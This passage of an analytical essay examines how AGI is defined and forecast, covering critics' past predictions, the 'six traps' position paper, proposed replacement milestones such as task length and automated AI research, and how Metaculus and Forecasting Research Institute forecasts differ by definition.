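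His broader conclusion, that language models are not enough for human-level intelligence, may still be right. A robot that clears a table has to predict how far a glass will slide, and writing a correct sentence about tables doesn't show that a model can do this. But predicting the slide is a harder requirement than the one in his example, and a critic who adopts it should admit that the original prediction failed.

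Gary Marcus made a more useful set of predictions in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet. He listed five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it;
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
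- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus would lose the bet if AI completed three of the tasks. He set the tasks, the deadline and the pass mark in advance, so neither side can easily change the criteria later. The deadline is still years away.

### A critic who was half right

A critic can be right about a method and wrong about what machines will do, as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was. From the 1960s he argued that researchers could not capture intelligence in explicit rules, because people rely on bodily skills and a background sense of what matters. He fairly described the leading research at the time, in which programmers wrote rules for handling symbols, and those programs did have great trouble with common sense. The later successes in recognising pictures and translating languages came largely from neural networks, which learn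 from examples rather than from hand-written rules.

Dreyfus drew attention to how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him. Thirty years later Deep Blue beat Kasparov, mostly by searching through huge numbers of moves, without anything like a human player's intuition. Dreyfus had good reasons to think that rule-based programs wouldn't think as people do, but those reasons didn't justify expecting such programs to keep losing at chess.

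### Whether advocates answer the critics

Advocates of AGI should have to describe their critics accurately too. The common reply that sceptics have been wrong before is a good reason to be wary of the word "never", but it doesn't answer someone who points out that Astra fails to retain what it learns. Hassabis's reply to LeCun also only partly addressed LeCun's argument, because the two men meant different things by "general". Chen, Belkin and their co-authors did better in *Nature*, where they listed several objections and answered each one, though they left out Searle's.

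Landgrebe and Smith make the same mistake in the other direction. They say that defenders of machine intelligence rely on the universal approximation theorem and on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They cite the original papers from the 1980s but no recent writer who uses these ideas to answer the book. They also don't discuss the *Nature* article, which came out eight months before their essay and bases its argument on what the models can do rather than on either idea.

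OpenAI's two audits are the best example here of an advocate taking critics seriously. The company had helped create SWE-bench Verified, and it published examples of its own model's contamination. It may also have been glad to retire the test, since progress on it had slowed to six percentage points in six months. But readers can inspect the published examples whatever the company's motive was.

### What AI researchers think of current methods

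In March 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. Many experts therefore shared the critics' doubts about present methods, and claims that all experts expected bigger models to be enough were wrong.

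The survey has limits as evidence. Its respondents answered before most of the results of 2025 and 2026, and some may have changed their minds since. The phrase "current approaches" is ambiguous, because reinforcement learning on checkable problems could count as scaling up or as a new method. Respondents may also have had different definitions of AGI in mind. Someone whose definition required a robot that can cook in any kitchen could answer "very unlikely" and still agree with Chen and colleagues about everything language models can do.

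The question was about one way of reaching AGI, so the 76 per cent includes people who expect AGI to come from another method. The figure therefore doesn't support Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no method will ever work.

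## Whether to replace AGI with more specific milestones

The respondents to the AAAI survey may have meant different things by AGI, which makes their answers hard to interpret. Some researchers think this kind of confusion is a reason to stop using AGI as a goal. The most detailed case for this is *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper that Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

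### The six traps

The illusion of consensus arises when people use the same word and wrongly assume they share a goal. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, imagines three people discussing AGI. One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with tools, another means an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a conscious machine that works exactly like a human brain. They could agree that the world must prepare for AGI and then prepare for three different things. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to disagreement that goes unnoticed, not to disputed words as such. People also disagree about what privacy is, and the paper cites the view that this helps the concept adapt to new technology.

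People presume value-neutrality when they treat a goal as purely technical even though it involves a judgment about what is desirable. The paper's example is universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on how well it achieves goals, whatever the goals are, so an agent that is good at fraud can score as well as one that is good at teaching. That is acceptable in a measure, but researchers who make a high score their goal have judged that more of this ability is worth having, and no formula can justify that judgment.

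Developers take on "generality debt" when they rely on a tool's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that save work now and cause more later. An engineer can test a dosing program on the drugs and patients it will be used for, but nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a system that is supposed to work anywhere. A hospital that buys a "general" assistant therefore has to find out for itself which jobs the assistant does safely. The paper also lists eight meanings of "general" in machine learning, such as doing many tasks, being trainable for any task, and accepting many kinds of input. A program that turns any photograph, recording or text into a list of keywords is general only in the last of these three senses.

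Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the other traps supercharging bad science, the goal lottery and normalized exclusion:

- Bad science includes claims too vague to refute, such as crediting a model with "imagination" because it links objects to a wider visual context.
- In a goal lottery, luck or money decides what researchers work on. The paper's examples are OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and the race for top benchmark scores, which it suspects that even the ARC tests encourage.
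- Exclusion means that affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say in the goals.

The paper gives good evidence that these problems exist, but much less that the word "AGI" makes them worse. One of its examples of exclusion is image-recognition software that was still mislabelling Black people more than eight years after the problem came to light. People can build such software and neglect its faults without the concept of AGI. A better test would be to compare papers that mention AGI with similar papers that don't, and count the vague claims in each.

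### A word that worked better from a distance

Toner thinks "AGI" used to be a useful word. In the early 2000s, AI programs did single jobs such as filtering spam, so the word described something very different and the details hardly mattered. Similarly, a driver in Rome can simply head for Denmark, but a driver who has reached Denmark needs the name of a town. The best systems of 2026 meet some definitions of AGI and fall far short of others because AI's abilities are very uneven. If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

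Toner says people now use "AGI" either to predict a sudden change, as in "once we have AGI, everything will be different", or to say that AI still has a long way to go. The term works badly for both purposes because a listener may think AGI is already here. For the first, Toner would instead name the development that is supposed to cause the change, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. For the second, she suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today" or simply "superintelligence".

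Some of these replacements are clearer than others. An inspector could check whether AI systems run power stations and chip factories without people. But Toner's list also includes AI that is as adaptable as humans and AI that is conscious, and both would revive the arguments over definitions. She admits that "superintelligence" is fuzzy too and is useful only because it is still far off, so it may also become less useful as AI advances.

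### Whether anything follows from reaching AGI

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more basically that no threshold of capability would have sudden effects, however well it was defined. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it changed world politics at once.

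Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, because firms have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. They also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which depends on what people allow it to do. For example, however capable an AI is, it can't outperform medical researchers at their jobs if society won't let it run large experiments on people. They conclude that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system, so they think testing for it in a laboratory would be absurd.

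The argument works well for effects that require millions of people to adopt AI, but less well for misuse. A criminal whose model can break into well-defended networks doesn't have to wait for other people to reorganise their work, so that ability could matter as soon as a model has it. Even so, this is a reason to set a threshold for hacking ability rather than for AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar concession about self-improving AI. They doubt that it would lead to explosive progress, but they accept that they could be wrong and want early warning. They say definitions of AGI would not provide this warning, since a system might be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI.

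*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that Narayanan foresees systems that chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to. Such systems would be AGI or close to it, so "normal technology" seems an odd name for them. The complaint about the name is fair, but Narayanan could call these systems AGI and still deny that their arrival would change anything suddenly.

### The case for keeping the term

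Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should pursue many specific goals, and that people usually want AGI as a goal because they want one grand vision for the field. They recognise the main alternative to their view, which is that a distant common aim can hold a field together. They also credit Morris and colleagues with showing how better definitions might avoid some of the traps, and admit that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids them all. But they think the word has become so loaded that careful definitions won't stop the hype.

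The first reply is an argument only against making AGI the field's sole goal, since a field with many goals could include AGI. If researchers do need a single aim, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which is much vaguer than any definition of AGI. For example, a chatbot that comforts lonely people might also keep them from seeing their friends, and the proposed aim doesn't settle whether such a chatbot benefits them. The paper suggests deciding such questions by democratic deliberation, which is reasonable but would not give an engineer a target.

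Keeping the term also lets people compare forecasts over time, as long as its meaning doesn't drift. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five kinds of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. Nobody could see such a trend if forecasters changed their target every year. But the comparison requires only a fixed definition, which could have any name.

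The best argument for keeping AGI is that narrow milestones can miss breadth. Suppose one program writes software, another negotiates contracts and a third keeps accounts, all at expert level. They would pass three milestones, yet none of them could run a small business alone. Critics of the term can answer that anyone who cares about that should set a milestone for running a small business. This works when the speaker has a particular consequence in mind, but not when the worry is that a very broad system might do something nobody has thought of, because then there is no particular job to set a milestone for.

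### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who rejected every definition of AGI they examined, want the field to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they can't. The measure is how fast it learns new tasks. The proposal resembles Chollet's, but its supporters don't want to measure progress against humans, since a system that practises against itself can surpass people without imitating them. They also favour specialised systems, with one AI for folding proteins and another for folding laundry.

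Goldfeder and colleagues don't provide a test, so anyone designing one would first have to decide what "fast" means. If one system learns a game in an hour on 1,000 chips and another learns it in ten hours on one chip, the first takes less time, but the second uses a hundredth of the computing. They also don't say how fast a system must be to qualify.

The scope of SAI is also unclear. The paper's abstract describes SAI as learning to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do", while the formal definition covers *any* task humans can do and requires only the tasks beyond human reach to be useful. A system that could learn everything except juggling would fail the formal definition but might meet the one in the abstract. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they don't define usefulness precisely. They mention economic value and agreement in society as possible standards, but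 leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument.

How judges measure importance would still change their verdicts. For example, a system might be able to learn to design drugs and write advertisements but not to comfort a dying patient. Judges might overlook this gap if they measured importance by wages, but notice it if they asked the public. "Anything important" is therefore less clear than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work", which at least specifies a kind of importance. If economic value became the standard for SAI as well, the two definitions would cover many of the same tasks. SAI still improves on OpenAI's definition because it is based on whether a system can learn and includes useful abilities that no human has.

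### Length of tasks

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long a human expert would need for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, as of 20 April 2026, the best model could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts surveyed that spring expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so one model raised it most of the way to their forecast in less than three weeks.

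A scale based on task length shows gradual progress without anyone having to declare that AI has arrived. But the length of a task depends on who does it. A programmer who wrote the software might fix a fault in 20 minutes, while an equally skilled newcomer needs three hours. The required success rate also matters, since 80 per cent may be fine for a first draft but useless for a payroll system. Still, these choices are easier to state than the meaning of "general", and readers can see how they affect the result.

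The larger problem is that METR's measure covers only software work. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes a broader version. A "1-minute AGI" would beat humans at tasks such as answering questions about a short text, a "1-hour AGI" at diagnosing patients or writing short articles, and a "1-day AGI" at negotiating business deals or running scientific experiments. This restores the missing breadth, but somebody again has to decide which tasks of each length to include.

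### Automating AI research

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains that automated AI research attracts attention as a milestone because some experts believe that AI systems that improve AI development will cause an explosion of capabilities. "Automated" could refer to the share of the work that AI does or to how much faster research becomes, and the two can differ greatly. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go ten times faster. But if most of the time was spent waiting for experiments to run, the same AI might save very little of it.

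The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two alternative conditions for its highest level of self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The speed condition is more exact, but someone has to judge what counts as a generation, and the condition can be met only after months of rapid progress, which is late for a warning.

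An AI developer is best placed to measure how much of its own research is automated, because the research takes place inside the company. The company might announce automation early to impress investors, or late if the announcement would require it to add costly safeguards. Outside auditors could check the company's records, but they would need access to unreleased models and to data on how the researchers spend their time.

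### How the definition changes the forecast

Metaculus, a site where volunteers make forecasts, has two long-running questions about general AI. Each requires a single unified system to meet four conditions, which *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises.

"Weakly general AI" has to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90 per cent on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense in reading;
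- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The "first general AI system" has to:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it;
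- assemble a complicated model car when given suitable robotic parts and written instructions;
- answer at least 75 per cent of the questions correctly in every subject of a large knowledge test, and 90 per cent on average;
- solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

An older version of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, had the same four conditions but called a system that met them "an artificial general intelligence". Only the name changed, but anyone who remembers a forecast by its headline could think the target had changed too.

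The Forecasting Research Institute used a very different definition in its survey of April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. Superforecasters, in the table below, are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

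| Target | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI system | Metaculus | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | Institute's superforecasters | 2028 | |
| 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | Institute's experts | 2030 | |
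| 80% success on 8-hour software tasks | General public | 2037 | |
| The institute's AGI | Institute's superforecasters | 2047 | |
| The institute's AGI | Institute's experts | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |

The figures in the first two rows come from an undated list of Metaculus questions, which includes a result from mid-May 2026 and so is at least that recent. The general AI in the Metaculus question is forecast to arrive about 19 years before the experts' AGI, although a headline writer might call both "AGI".

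Differences between the definitions explain at least some of this gap. A developer could train one model for the four tasks in the weak question, and it might be useless for anything else. A system that beat nearly all professionals in every office job except one would still fail the institute's definition. The institute's definition isn't harder to meet in every respect, since it doesn't require the system to build a model car.

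The survey also shows how much a forecast can depend on the milestone, even when the same people are forecasting. The institute's experts gave 2030 for the eight-hour software tasks and 2050 for AGI, and the superforecasters gave 2028 and 2047. On Metaculus, where many of the same people probably answer both questions, the two forecasts are about three years apart.

In these data, forecasts differ less between groups of people judging the same target than between targets. Experts and superforecasters differ by three years on AGI and by two on the software tasks, though the public's median for those tasks is nine years later than the superforecasters'. *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a play-money market that uses Metaculus's conditions, gives an expected year of 2036, more than five years after the Metaculus median. But the market's figure is undated, and a few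 very late forecasts can raise an expected value without moving a median.

We don't know how much of the 19 years is due to definition. Nobody has asked the institute's panel to forecast under the Metaculus conditions, or Metaculus users to forecast under the panel's, and Metaculus users may simply expect faster progress. The forecasts also come from different times, and Metaculus forecasts can change substantially. In October 2025, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the page for the weak question, showed medians of October 2027 for weakly general AI and June 2033 for the first general system. In the more recent list behind the table, the first median had barely changed, while the second was more than two and a half years earlier under the same conditions.

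The institute's forecast years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, around 2057. That makes the gap with Metaculus about 27 years, though this estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers. Panelists also had to predict when their colleagues would agree that a system qualified, which could be later than when it first did.

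A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the target as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top human is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but a system could do the vast majority of tasks and still fail in a whole occupation. The institute could ask the same panel to forecast both the Metaculus conditions and its own at the same time, with one fixed wording for each. This would separate the effect of the definition from the effect of who is forecasting.
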